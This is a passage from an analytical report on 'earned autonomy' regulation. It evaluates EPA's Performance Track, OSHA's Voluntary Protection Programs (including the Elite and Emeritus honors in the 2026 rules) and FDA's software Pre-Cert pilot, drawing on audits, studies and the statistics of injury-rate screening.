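One comparison does favor EPA's screening. Fei Yu, working with Coglianese, analyzed fifteen years of toxic-release reports from about 200 applicants. In the two statistical models with the fullest controls, admitted facilities released about three million pounds less on average than facilities that EPA rejected or that withdrew. EPA did not use these reports in its decisions, so its paper screening seems to have detected a real difference among applicants. But the difference was not statistically significant when Yu weighted the releases by risk or looked at discharges to water. The analysis also covers only facilities that applied, so it cannot show how members compared with the rest of their industry.

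The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton made a wider comparison for Coglianese and Nash, using an EPA model that ranks facilities by pounds of toxic chemicals released and by relative health risk. The risk score accounts for how toxic the chemicals are, how they spread and how many people they reach. The firm found rankings for 129 of the 391 facilities that EPA's registry listed as members in early 2004. If these members were typical of all facilities that report toxic releases, about a quarter of them would fall in each row of the table.

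| Position among all reporting facilities | Members, by pounds released | Members, by health risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 21% | 20% |
| Second quarter | 15% | 16% |
| Third quarter | 22% | 36% |
| Highest quarter | 43% | 29% |

On both measures, 64% of the members were in the worse half. This does not mean they were badly run, because the rankings do not adjust for a plant's size, output or industry. A large, careful factory in a city can rank worse than a small, careless one in the country. The rankings also use data from 2000 or earlier, so they describe the facilities at about the time the program began and cannot show how membership affected them.

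Size matters more when deciding which plants to inspect less. If something goes wrong at a plant that inspectors skipped, the harm depends on how much material the plant handles and how many people live nearby. Risk-based inspection would have moved these plants up the list because of that potential harm, but Performance Track moved them down because of their paperwork and past record.

None of these studies measured whether members' compliance slipped after inspections became less frequent, which was the central risk in Harrington's model.

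### The facilities that wanted recognition

If no one could show that members performed better, something else must have set them apart from the many eligible facilities that never applied. Coglianese and Nash looked for that difference in two ways.

Researchers first compared five members with five similar facilities outside the program. They chose the members at random from the early joiners in one region, after excluding Johnson & Johnson's plants and any that did not have to report toxic releases. They matched each member with a nonmember in the same narrow industry that had a similar number of employees, compliance record and surrounding community. All ten facilities had clean records for at least two years and some form of management system, and nine had reduced their toxic releases.

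In interviews, environmental managers at member and nonmember facilities described much the same pressures from customers, neighbors and the law, but their companies viewed voluntary programs differently. Managers at member facilities said their bosses supported joining, and several called it an easy decision because they already did most of what EPA required. One hoped to live down a "tainted past". Members' managers described membership as advertising and expected it to help if they ever had a minor violation. Managers at nonmember facilities saw little point in trying to win over regulators or environmental groups. They wanted clear rules from the government and preferred to spend their time running the plant.

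Coglianese and Nash call the members "extroverts". They found no significant difference in environmental performance between members and nonmembers in their interviews, but the study was poorly suited to finding one because they had matched the facilities on compliance, which made a difference in compliance unlikely. The pairs do show that two facilities with similar records can make opposite decisions about joining, and that attitudes toward publicity help to explain why.

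For the second study, Coglianese and Nash sent a survey to 3,346 facilities (the article gives 3,947 elsewhere), including every applicant to the program and a random selection from four industries with many members. They received 678 replies. The response rate among delivered questionnaires was 33% for applicants and 21% for the random sample. The table gives average ratings, where a higher number means more.

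| Survey question | Applicants | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Top managers' support for voluntary programs | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Importance of government recognition | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| How often the facility seeks the views of community or environmental groups | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Value of recognition as a top performer | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Value of exemption from inspections | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Value of reporting less often | 3.4 | 3.5 |
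| Concern that government would look more closely at the facility | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Own environmental performance compared with others | 4.6 | 4.2 |

Applicants and non-applicants put the same value on avoiding inspections, which is some reassurance about adverse selection. Applicants were also less worried about closer government attention, which one would not expect of companies with a lot to hide. But these results probably depend on how small the relief was, and a program that offered more could attract different applicants.

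The last row of the table complicates the finding, because applicants rated their own environmental performance higher and said they went beyond the law in more areas (4.7 out of nine, against 3.4). They may have been somewhat better, but companies that enjoy public praise may also grade themselves more generously, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations. Coglianese and Nash therefore say only that members could not be shown to be top performers. For EPA, the distinction between unproven and untrue made little practical difference, since it was granting relief based on a claim it could not support.

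Extroverted companies can still be useful to a regulator because they let officials see how a plant works. EPA learned from its visits to members that self-audited management systems tended to deteriorate. But an agency can learn from such visits without reducing its inspections.

### Why the program closed

Under the Bush administration, EPA kept expanding Performance Track despite the critical evaluations. It disputed the Inspector General's report, which came out in 2007, and that year admitted 152 facilities, more than in any year since the program's first.

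Press coverage did more damage. NBC's evening news questioned the members' credentials in April 2008, and on December 9 the *Philadelphia Inquirer* ran a front-page investigation headlined "Green Club an EPA Charade". Shiffman (2009) summarized its findings in *Obama expected to kill key Bush EPA program*. EPA had recruited companies with poor environmental records and did not independently verify that members met their goals. At least a dozen members had increased their toxic releases. EPA had also recruited Olin's chlorine factory in Tennessee, which still used a nineteenth-century mercury process. The agency was struggling to find new members and had turned to gift shops and post offices.

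The *Inquirer* also counted more than 100 violations by members since 2003 and $15.25 million in fines. DuPont accounted for two-thirds of that total with a single payment, over a charge that it had withheld information about a pollutant's health effects. EPA admitted individual facilities to Performance Track, so a fine on a large company is weak evidence of how well its member plants were run. The complaint about verification is stronger because it concerns the program's design and is consistent with the findings of the Inspector General and of Coglianese and Nash.

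The December article quoted Lisa Jackson, who called Performance Track "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value". Six days later, President-elect Obama announced that he would nominate her to run EPA. In February 2009 the House of Representatives passed a spending bill that cut the program's budget sharply, and on March 16 Jackson halted it. She wrote in her memorandum that Performance Track "was developed in a different era" and mentioned requests from members of Congress and others. A senior EPA official told Shiffman that the *Inquirer*'s findings had played a part, and that the program was not doing what EPA had created it to do. Money probably mattered too, since the program's budget had grown to $4.7 million a year. Staff in some of the agency's regulatory offices also thought that writing special rules for so few plants was a poor use of time.

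Jackson made this decision before EPA's own outside assessment was finished. In August 2008, EPA had hired the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to study the program, and after the House vote it asked the researchers to hurry so that their results could inform the budget. Because the decision had already been made, Hassell, Clancy and colleagues looked for lessons for other voluntary programs in *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track* (RAND, 2010). They warn that their study was not designed to measure the program's effect on the environment or to judge the decision to close it.

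In its summary, RAND describes "mixed success" and encourages EPA to keep looking for new approaches alongside ordinary regulation. Coglianese and Nash report that the RAND team thought EPA had not specified its membership criteria well enough, which exposed it to accusations of rewarding undeserving facilities. The team also regretted the loss of the planned second tier. Hassell and colleagues recommend that EPA find new ways to validate environmental performance independently.

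Members could keep their certificates as a record of past achievement, but the relief stopped. EPA removed members' flags from its compliance database so that inspectors would treat them like any other facility. When Coglianese and Nash published their study five years later, at least 15 states were still running nearly identical programs.

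## OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982

OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) were the model for Performance Track and have outlasted it by more than 17 years. OSHA launched them in July 1982, and its latest rules for them took effect in June 2026. VPP admits individual worksites that have low injury rates and a working system for managing hazards. OSHA takes these sites off its list for routine inspections.

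In its 1982 notices, which Coglianese and Nash quote, OSHA gave the two usual reasons for earned autonomy, that it had too few inspectors and that companies knew their own hazards better than it did. It proposed six programs and launched three: Star for sites with fully developed safety programs, Praise for low-hazard industries, and Try for firms that wanted to experiment.

The first version also offered members exemptions from the safety standards themselves. OSHA withdrew that offer in 1985, and members have since had to follow the same rules as everyone else. OSHA's remaining concession is narrower than EPA's, which relaxed some hazardous-waste rules for Performance Track members.

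### The injury-rate test

OSHA now gives Star status to sites whose safety systems it considers exemplary. Merit sites have good systems that need some improvement, and they normally reach Star within two or three years. In 2008, Star sites made up more than 95% of the federally run program, according to *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates agencies for Congress. Twenty-two states run their own versions.

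To reach Star, a site must have two injury rates below its industry's average. The total case rate counts every nonfatal injury and illness that the law requires an employer to record. The second rate, known as DART, counts only the cases that led to days away from work, restricted duties or a transfer to another job. OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026) gives the same formula for both:

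rate = (cases ÷ hours worked) × 200,000

A rate of 3.0 means three cases a year per 100 full-time workers, who together work about 200,000 hours in that time. The site calculates its rate from three years of cases and hours and compares it with the average that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes for its industry.

OSHA once required a site's injury rate to be below its industry's latest published average. Since a change in 2003, the rate has only had to be below the average for any one of the last three published years. GAO dates the change to 2008, but the trade magazine ISHN explains that the 2008 manual incorporated revisions from December 2003 (*VPP Re-Approval Process Changed*, 2008). When an industry is getting safer, the oldest of the three averages is the highest, so a site can pass with an injury rate above the latest average.

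### How much luck the test lets through

Three years of injuries is a small sample at most worksites. If an industry averages 3.0 recorded injuries a year per 100 full-time employees, a site with 100 full-time employees that is exactly as safe as the average would have an expected 9 injuries in three years. It passes with 8 or fewer. Assuming that injuries happen independently and at a steady rate (a Poisson distribution), it has about a 46% chance of passing. A site with an injury rate 20% higher would have an expected 10.8 injuries and still have about a 25% chance of passing.

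Now suppose the industry's rate was 3.4 two years earlier. If the site can use that year for comparison, it passes with 10 injuries.

| Site's true injury rate | Injuries expected in three years | Chance of passing against 3.0 | Chance of passing against 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average | 4.5 | 96% | 99% |
| Average | 9 | 46% | 71% |
| 20% worse | 10.8 | 25% | 48% |
| 50% worse | 13.5 | 8% | 21% |

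Choosing the easiest year nearly doubles the chance that the site 20% worse than average passes. These figures cover only the total case rate. A site must pass on both rates, so the true chances are somewhat lower.

A small site can use the best three of its last four years if two injuries in a year would be enough to bring its rate up to the industry average. The rule keeps one unlucky year from disqualifying a safe workplace, but it also helps unsafe ones. For a 50-employee site whose true injury rate is 20% above an industry average of 3.0, dropping the worst year raises the chance of passing from 37% to 64%.

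Luck matters much less at large sites. A site with 1,000 employees that was 20% worse than average would meet a benchmark of 3.0 only about 3% of the time. But the median member in 2008 had 145 employees, and 39% of members had fewer than 100.

Sites also choose when to apply, and it makes sense to apply after a period with few injuries. Over three separate three-year periods, the 100-person site that is 20% worse than average has a 58% chance of passing at least once. Some members' injury rates will therefore rise after they join even if nothing at the site has changed.

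### The site visit

So many ordinary small sites meet the injury-rate requirement that selection has to depend mostly on the other entry requirements. A site's safety management system must have been operating for at least a year. The OSHA manual requires seven elements, including worker participation, hazard control, training and coordination with contractors. Applicants must have no open OSHA investigation and no confirmed willful violation in the past five years. If the workers have a union, it must sign the application or state that it does not object, and it can later end the site's membership by withdrawing its support.

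OSHA then visits the site, whereas EPA admitted Performance Track members based on their written applications. For the first review, three to five OSHA staff usually spend about four days checking injury records, interviewing workers and managers, and walking through the site. Applicants have 90 days to fix any violations the team finds. OSHA's enforcement staff cannot use what the team learns unless the site refuses to correct a hazard and the head of OSHA agrees to act, which gives sites less reason to hide problems. OSHA ordinarily returns to Star sites every three to five years and to Merit sites every 18 to 24 months.

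Volunteers from other member sites, whom OSHA trains and calls Special Government Employees, carry out part of these reviews. In a speech in August 2025, an OSHA official called their program "the backbone of VPP". The volunteers bring practical knowledge that a government inspector may lack. They also work for companies that benefit from VPP's good name, and other members' staff will review those companies' sites in turn.

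OSHA accepted between 83% and 99% of applicants in four of its regions, compared with 75% at Performance Track. Acceptance rates could be high even with strict screening, because OSHA staff and existing members help sites prepare, and a site that expects to fail a four-day inspection has little reason to invite one.

### What members gain and what they still face

OSHA removes members from its lists for programmed (routine) inspections. It conducted 17,170 of these inspections in fiscal year 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agencies Show No Signs of Relaxing Enforcement for 2026* (2025). Most workplaces are rarely inspected this way, so the exemption matters mainly in the high-hazard industries that OSHA targets. Members also get a flag and a plaque. Some told GAO that their workers' compensation premiums had fallen along with their injury rates.

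Inspectors still visit member sites after a worker's complaint, a death, an accident that hospitalizes three or more people, and some other severe injuries. Like every employer, members must report deaths within eight hours, and amputations, hospital admissions and the loss of an eye within 24 hours. They also send OSHA a yearly evaluation of their own safety system.

Under the current OSHA manual, a member site that has a death or a catastrophe becomes inactive within 30 days and must stop displaying its flag. Once inspectors issue citations, the regional office meets with the site's managers and decides whether to seek the site's removal from the program. A site that OSHA terminates must wait three years to reapply, while one that withdraws to avoid termination can reapply a year after the enforcement case closes, so a site facing termination does better to withdraw first.

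That helps explain why OSHA terminated only 31 sites in the program's first 33 years. The figure excludes sites that withdrew at OSHA's request, so it understates how many lost their place. The public learns less from a withdrawal than from a termination, because a site that quit under pressure looks much like one that closed or lost interest.

### Growth and the auditors' findings

In 2003, OSHA announced plans to open the program to more kinds of workplace. Its goal in those years was 8,000 sites, about eight times the 2003 membership. The national office gave each region a yearly target for new approvals, and membership rose from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. Post offices were part of the growth, as they were at Performance Track, and the program had 157 postal facilities by the end of 2008. By then OSHA had also admitted seven of its own area offices as role models for other federal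 agencies.

Several regional administrators told GAO that they would struggle to expand the program further with the staff they had. Each new member needed a four-day review and regular visits afterward. GAO pointed out that this work left fewer resources for sites outside the program, although one purpose of VPP had been to free resources for those sites. Even 8,000 member sites would have been less than 0.1% of the 8.6 million workplaces that GAO counted.

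GAO's audit found that OSHA did not reliably act when a site stopped meeting the standard. In 2007, 12% of sites had at least one three-year injury rate above their industry's average. One site reported a rate of 10.0 in an industry that averaged 2.4. Another's rate had exceeded its industry's average in each of the previous four years, and the site still held Star status.

Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 member sites. The program's files contained no record of how its staff had responded, so GAO interviewed them and read the separate inspection files. Five sites had withdrawn, OSHA had put five on probation for a year, and three cases were still under investigation. The other 17 stayed in the program until their next scheduled review, including one with three fatal accidents.

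The reviews had gaps. From 2000 to 2006, almost 10% of sites received shortened visits that covered only one or two of the four elements OSHA then required. In nearly 80% of the cases GAO examined, the regional office had not obtained the approval it needed to look at workers' medical records, which it used to check whether a site was reporting its injuries.

Four years later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) reported similar problems:

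| Finding for fiscal year 2012 | Sites (of 1,834) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Injury rates above the industry average for two or three years | 157 | 9% |
| Kept in the program after citations for serious, willful or repeat violations | 79 | 4% |
| Overdue for a review visit | 200 | 11% |

OSHA was mostly following its own policy, which let a site remain in the program for up to six years with above-average rates, because OSHA waited three or four years to establish that the rates were high and then allowed two more to bring them down. The Inspector General also found that OSHA tracked the program in at least 11 inconsistent databases, so it could not say exactly how many members it had.

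The Inspector General concluded that the sites in the first two rows, 13% of members, "did not fully protect their employees". OSHA replied that injury rates are only one of many factors it considers, and that a site above its industry's average is not necessarily failing its workers. This reply has some merit, because a 100-person site that is truly twice as safe as its industry will still record 9 or more injuries in three years about 4% of the time. Some of the 157 sites were therefore probably good ones with bad luck. The reply is less convincing for the 79 sites with citations, because inspectors had found violations there and the program's rules did not require anyone to ask what had caused them.

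### Injury rates and disasters

Even a perfectly measured injury rate is a poor measure of the risk of a disaster. Most recorded injuries are things like cuts, falls and strained backs, many of which a company can prevent with better gloves, ladders and lifting equipment. Chemical plant explosions have other causes, such as a corroded pipe, a blocked relief valve or an alarm that operators have learned to ignore. A plant can reduce common injuries for years while these hazards get worse.

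A clean record on disasters is not much help either. Suppose a well-run plant has a major explosion once in 1,000 years on average, and a badly run one once in 100. Over three years, the well-run plant has a 99.7% chance of no explosion and the badly run plant has a 97% chance. Three years without an explosion are therefore almost no evidence of which plant is which, even though the badly run one is ten times as dangerous.

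The way OSHA calculates the rates widens the gap. Both rates exclude deaths. They also leave out contractors' employees unless the site supervises them directly, and companies often hire contractors for dangerous jobs such as maintenance. Members report injuries among larger contractors' employees separately.

GAO documented one member site that kept its Star status after a fatal accident there led inspectors to cite the employer for ten violations. Inspectors classed seven as serious, meaning there was a substantial probability of death or serious physical harm. Another violation concerned discrepancies in the site's injury log, which supplies the numbers for OSHA's entry test.

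This weakness matters because chemical companies are the program's largest group, with almost 300 sites in 2008. OSHA does examine these plants in other ways. Under its manual, a specialist auditor must pick at least one complete process at any site that handles large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals. The auditor follows the process through the plant, checking the hazard analysis, operating procedures and training records. The site also answers questions about these processes every year.

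A review of this kind can find a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone. But the manual is lenient about one of the most important hazards, deficiencies in the pressure relief systems that keep vessels from bursting. If reviewers find that a member's system falls short of good engineering practice, the site must put interim protections in place and spend a year on probation while it completes an engineering study and a repair plan. It can then return to full Star status before it finishes the repairs, which can take two years, or four in rare cases. The extra time is reasonable because the work is slow and rushing it has its own dangers, but it is harder to see why the site should be exempt from routine inspections in the meantime.

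### Whether membership makes sites safer

OSHA's main evidence for the program is that members report injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. Officials told GAO that this made further evaluation unnecessary. However, OSHA admits sites to Star because their rates are below average, so members would look safer than their industries even if joining changed nothing.

The reported rates are also unreliable. GAO compared the rates sites had reported with those OSHA's reviewers found on visits, and they differed at 35% of the sites with data. One site had reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7. The Inspector General later examined 63 visits, chosen by judgment rather than at random. In 38 of them, the rate from the visit differed by more than 50% from the rate based on the employer's own reports. Some employees told GAO that managers used the program's injury limits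 to press them not to report injuries. An entry test that rewards low rates gives managers a reason to apply this pressure, and a site would look safer as its workers became less willing to report injuries.

OSHA commissioned one evaluation, after GAO recommended it in 2004. The Gallup Organization sent a questionnaire to all 834 sites then in the federal program and reported in 2005. GAO rejected the result. Only 46% of sites responded and 34% completed the questionnaire, nobody checked the injury figures they supplied, and the study did not account for other reasons that injuries might have fallen. Two-thirds of the report concerned members' outreach to other companies. Gallup surveyed only members, so it could not compare them with similar sites outside the program.

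When Coglianese and Nash examined VPP about ten years later, they knew of no independent, systematic academic study of it. OSHA still reviews members' injury rates each year, including those for 2024, but comparing them with industry averages cannot separate the effect of joining from the effect of selection. A fair test would compare later injury counts at sites that narrowly qualified for entry and sites that narrowly missed.

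Some workers told GAO that the program had improved cooperation among managers, employees and OSHA, and that at one site it had led to repairs workers had sought for several years. Other workers worried that standards slipped after the first review. Both accounts could be true, since sites have a reason to fix problems before a four-day inspection, and the next one may be five years away.

### Reforms after 2009

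OSHA agreed with GAO's recommendations and set up a task force made up almost entirely of its own regional and local officials. The task force proposed 34 changes, according to ISHN's *OSHA task force proposes 34 VPP reforms*. It found that OSHA's staff believed the program worked, but that muddled guidance, inaccurate data and inconsistencies between regions had caused problems. In 2011 the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organization, found that a database OSHA used to monitor the program was missing deaths at member sites, according to Safety+Health's *Washington Update*.

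OSHA's handling of deaths at member sites improved. A May 2013 policy required regional offices to make a site inactive after a death or catastrophe, review the inspection report and recommend whether to keep the site in the program. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs Require Better Information* (2017) found that OSHA had followed up properly with all 23 members that reported such an accident between July 2013 and September 2016.

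OSHA might also have failed to connect some accidents to members. If a contractor's employee died at a member site, the contractor had to report the death but might not mention that the site belonged to the program. OSHA had no searchable list of members' contractors to compare with its accident reports, and about 12% of members did not have to list their contractors. One member reported that 1,478 contract workers had worked more than two million hours, but did not name any of their 97 employers until auditors asked.

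The program has also shrunk. The two Inspector General audits counted 1,834 members in 2012 and 1,410 in September 2016. These totals seem to exclude state-run programs, since OSHA listed about 2,220 federal and state sites in late 2015. When OSHA later asked for ideas on modernizing the program, the National Law Review's *OSHA Seeks to Modernize, Expand and Enhance Its Voluntary Protection Programs* reported about 300 fewer sites than before the pandemic.

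### The 2026 rules

The OSHA manual that took effect on June 16, 2026 replaces the four required elements of a safety system with seven and creates two honors for long-standing members. The members' association supports the changes, as Occupational Health & Safety reported in *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary Protection Programs* (2026).

The first honor, Elite, is for sites with at least 15 consecutive years in Star. OSHA will visit them every seven or eight years instead of every three to five. To qualify, a site must have had injury rates below its industry's average in each of the past five years, with no deaths, catastrophes or serious citations. This is a much better screen than the ordinary three-year test. A 100-person site with half the average injury rate would meet the total-case part of the Elite test about 35% of the time, and an exactly average site 1.4% of the time.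 The safer site would pass the ordinary test 96% of the time, and the average site 46%.

But Elite lets sites go longer without an outside check, and in Harrington's model the trusted firms that inspectors rarely visit are the ones that cheat. A site loses the status if its injury rates rise, a worker dies or inspectors issue a serious citation. Without routine inspections, a citation will usually follow a complaint or an accident. OSHA will also rely more on the site's self-evaluation, which must answer extra questions. Chemical plants can qualify, although these signals are least likely to reveal their worst hazards.

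OSHA plans to evaluate Elite after five years. Under the manual, the agency will consider ending Elite if too few sites accept the offer or keep the status, but the manual does not list increased danger at Elite sites as a reason to end it.

The second honor, Emeritus, instead lets a site with at least 25 consecutive years in Star leave the program with a letter of commendation and the right to buy a brass plate. The site no longer has to file evaluations or host review teams, and it goes back on the routine inspection list. OSHA can praise the site without promising to inspect it less, and its reviewers are free to visit other sites.

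Both honors are partly due to a staff shortage, which is likely to get worse. OSHA's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut its funding by 7%, to $582 million, and reduce its staff from the equivalent of 1,797 full-time employees in 2025 to 1,550. The request also includes proposed legislative language that would reserve money for VPP. The program has no detailed statute of its own. It is based on a general clause in the 1970 law that created OSHA, which directs the agency to encourage employers and workers to reduce hazards. OSHA therefore needed no new legislation to set the entry test, loosen it in 2003 or lengthen the gap between visits in 2026.

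## The FDA's software precertification pilot, 2017 to 2022

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried a comparable idea for medical software, but it had less legal freedom than OSHA and concluded after five years that it could not go further without action by Congress. Under its Software Precertification Pilot Program, or Pre-Cert, FDA would appraise a software company once. If the company did well, its products would face a shorter review before sale, or none. Of the three US programs, this one most resembles a trusted-developer regime, because it covered software and offered a lighter check before release.

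FDA never granted that relief. It closed the pilot in September 2022 without precertifying any company or authorizing any product through the new route. The pilot therefore provides no evidence on whether precertified companies would have stayed careful. It is more useful for judging how much a regulator can learn about a product by examining the company that made it.

### Software that changes faster than its review

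FDA regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The pilot covered software that does this on its own, such as an app that analyzes heart rhythms, but not software built into a machine such as a pump. The problem, according to FDA's working model for the program, *Software Precertification Program* (2019), was that software developers modify their products every few weeks to months, as they learn how the products perform and what users think of them, while hardware makers modify theirs every few months to years.

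Many moderate-risk devices reach the market through a 510(k), an application in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the maker later changes the intended use, or changes the device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it must apply again. This requirement suits a pump redesigned every three years better than an app redesigned every month.

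Under FDA's existing guidance, a company probably did not need a new 510(k) for an update that only strengthened protections against risks it already controlled. The rules most burdened updates that changed what the software did for patients, which are also the updates most worth checking.

### The proposed sequence

The FDA proposed four steps. It would appraise the company, decide whether a given product needed review, carry out a shortened review if it did, and monitor the product in use.

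A company that passed the appraisal would be precertified at one of two levels. Level 2 was for companies with a proven record of delivering and maintaining products. Level 1 was for those with a limited record, including companies that had never sold a medical device but had the procedures and culture to make a good one. Earned autonomy programs usually examine an applicant's past performance, as Performance Track and OSHA's program did, but a Level 1 company could qualify mainly on its management system.

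The company would then work out its product's risk type from how serious the patient's condition was and how much the software's output mattered to the medical decision. For example, software that diagnoses a critical condition is Type IV, the riskiest, while software that only informs the care of a serious condition is Type I. The FDA would confirm the type and use it, along with the company's level, to determine the product's review.

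| Risk type | First release | Major change | Minor change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Shortened review | Shortened review | No review |
| III | Shortened review | Level 1: shortened review; Level 2: no review | No review |
| II | Level 1: shortened review; Level 2: no review | No review | No review |
| I | No review | No review | No review |

The relief was large enough that a Level 2 company could release a major change to software that diagnoses a serious condition before anyone at FDA had looked at it. The bottom row offered less new relief because FDA already exempted some low-risk devices from review.

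Much of an ordinary application shows that the company develops software in an orderly way and contains little about the particular product. The FDA reasoned that it could shorten the review by checking those practices once per company instead of rereading the evidence for each product. Reviewers would still examine what was specific to the product, including its clinical data, hazards, labeling and security vulnerabilities.

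After release, the company would send FDA regular summaries of its performance measures, perhaps every quarter, and explain any odd results. FDA did not intend to publish the summaries. Repeated failures in shortened review could trigger another appraisal. So could a merger, a major restructuring, a move into a new field of medicine or a recurring safety problem, but only if FDA heard about it.

### Appraising a company

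FDA would judge companies on five "excellence principles":

- Product quality covered development, testing and maintenance.
- Patient safety meant treating safety as a critical factor in every decision.
- Clinical responsibility covered the conduct of clinical evaluations, as well as labeling and ease of use.
- Cybersecurity responsibility meant protecting products and dealing with security problems before they caused harm.
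- Proactive culture meant watching for problems, assessing what users needed and continuing to learn.

These are hard to observe directly, so the FDA divided them into elements in twelve areas, such as risk management, outsourcing and control of software changes. For each element, a company would describe what it did and show how it measured the result.

In a mid-year update, FDA (2019) described the first appraisals. Before each one, the company and FDA agreed on which part of the business to appraise, which products to use as examples and which staff would take part. The appraisal took three or four days, at the company or at FDA's headquarters. The FDA team had at least five members, with expertise in software, clinical matters, premarket review, compliance and business operations. Company staff explained how the chosen products were developed, demonstrated their tools and described how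 their measurements affected decisions.

FDA intended the visit to help its team understand what the company could do, not to serve as an audit, and collecting evidence of violations was not the main purpose. Companies are probably more candid with such visitors, as OSHA also assumed when it kept review findings from its enforcement staff. But a cooperative visit is a poor way to catch a company that wants to mislead, especially when the company has helped choose the examples.

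Because culture varies within a large firm, FDA also proposed to let the firm choose which business unit would be appraised. This makes the appraisal more accurate for that unit, but it also lets the firm put forward its best team. This would be safe only if FDA kept the regulatory relief from extending to the firm's other products.

The most useful lesson from the appraisals was that measurements of whether a company's processes worked over time were more informative than the written procedures alone, as FDA concluded in its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022). FDA found that some organizations could show that they followed their documented processes, while more mature ones could point to specific occasions when a measurement had led them to change a process or a product. An appraiser can check such a claim against dated records, which a company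 that has only just written its procedures will struggle to produce.

The FDA moved the appraisals online during the COVID-19 pandemic. At first it thought remote preparation could largely replace a site visit. In its final report, the agency called remote reviews valuable but said in-person visits had gone into considerably more depth.

### Tests that left ordinary review in place

The FDA needed to know whether an appraisal and a shortened review together supported a decision as well as an ordinary review did. It set out two tests in its test plan, which accompanied the working model and was also titled *Software Precertification Program* (2019).

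The retrospective test used applications that FDA had already decided. Staff cut each one down to the parts that a shortened review would include and added a mock summary of a company appraisal. Experienced reviewers generally reported that they could reach a decision from this material, and FDA announced in mid-2019 that the test had met its objectives.

That was a weak result. FDA had written the mock summary from its site visits to pilot participants and from public comments, so the summary may not have described the company whose product was under review. Reviewers were in effect assuming that the maker was competent, which a real appraisal would have to establish. Reviewers who were able to reach a decision may also have reached the wrong one. Jeff Shuren, who ran FDA's device center, was more cautious about the live appraisals. He noted in *U.S. FDA Update* (2019), his slides for an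 international meeting that September, that FDA needed to do more of them before drawing firm conclusions.

Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who represents device and software companies, also objected that FDA was "looking at the same information, only packaged differently", in comments republished by the firm Epstein Becker Green. This is partly unfair, since the program was meant to collect the shared information once and reuse it. But the time saved depends on how many products a company makes. An appraisal by five experts over three or four days takes 15 to 20 days of staff time, before any preparation. If each shortened review then saved five days, FDA would need three or four products from the same company to recover that time. Some small companies feared that the appraisal would be at least as burdensome as the ordinary route, according to a commentary on Mondaq.

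By the time of its final report, FDA had a less favorable view of the retrospective test. It had found that an appraisal summary should be either a bare statement that the company was precertified, which reviewers would accept without further checking, or a full report for them to study alongside the product. Anything in between raised more questions than it answered, particularly for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal. Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist, noted in *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* (2022) that writing a detailed report on how the appraisal applies to each device may take as much work as preparing the documents it replaces. So FDA could save much effort only by accepting the appraisal without checking it.

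The prospective test was better designed. The FDA would appraise a company, which would then submit a complete, ordinary application for a new product. Staff would hide most of the application and give a separate review team only the shortened package. If the team found a gap, it could ask to see specific hidden parts. The FDA would base its official decision on the full application, so no product would reach patients without ordinary review. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that Pear, a maker of prescription apps, had provided a new submission for the test.

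*Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) reports the FDA's interim results. The appraisals gave reviewers useful context, but reviewers still needed documents that tied the software's clinical evidence to its intended use. They also differed in which withheld material they needed to see to reach the same result as an ordinary review. This variation is a problem for any fixed list of what a trusted company may leave out. The FDA later decided that its plan to test with live applications had not been the best method.

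Even a completed test would have left large gaps in the evidence. Applied Clinical Trials reported that FDA chose nine companies, including Apple, from more than 100 applicants. FDA later added other volunteers. It wanted to learn whether excellent organizations make excellent products, but that required comparing them with mediocre companies, which had little reason to volunteer. With only strong companies in the test, an appraisal that rated every company excellent would have done as well as one that could distinguish strong companies from weak ones.

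The number of products was also small. Suppose FDA had compared the two routes for 20 products and reached the same decision every time. A shortened review that disagreed with ordinary review on 14% of products would still have about a one in twenty chance of matching it on all 20. FDA planned to treat the model as confirmed once it stopped needing changes over "multiple" submissions, a looser standard than a measured error rate.

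Every participant knew that the FDA would read its full application, so no company in the pilot was in the position of Harrington's trusted firms, which inspectors seldom visit. The FDA confirmed in its FAQ, *Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, that all products needing clearance or approval were going through the existing routes, and that it did not intend to give any company a "stamp of precertification" during the tests.

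### Objections from senators and lawyers

Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith wrote to the FDA in October 2018. They objected that the pilot relied heavily on design standards and data from products already in use to shorten or remove review, and asked which laws allowed this, MedTech Dive reported. The FDA replied in June 2019, calling the program critical to smart oversight of a fast-changing field and arguing that it could run the pilot under its existing powers.

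The senators were not satisfied, and in the fall of 2019 they sent a ten-page letter with 18 questions. They asked why companies' performance measures would be confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and why participants did not have to share data with the national system for evaluating health technology. They also questioned whether appraisals could keep the public safe, and whether Congress had meant the FDA to use an existing approval route to change its whole method of review. An FDA spokesperson said the pilot was necessary to test whether the approach worked, but conceded that a full program would need new legislation.

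Industry had similar doubts about the law. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, told FDA in March 2019 that the program might never reach its potential without authorization from Congress. RAPS reported that a regulatory director at GE Healthcare asked whether FDA needed new authority for the "No Review" route in particular. Thompson had raised the legal question from the start, and also called the working model about 70% of a complete proposal in *How many companies stand to benefit from the FDA Pre-Cert program?* (2019).

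In an article excerpted by Epstein Becker Green, Thompson argued that FDA had no legal way to separate a review inside the pilot from any other review, because Congress has given the agency that runs Medicare, but not FDA, the power to conduct pilots. Whatever FDA decided for a participant could therefore affect companies that had never joined.

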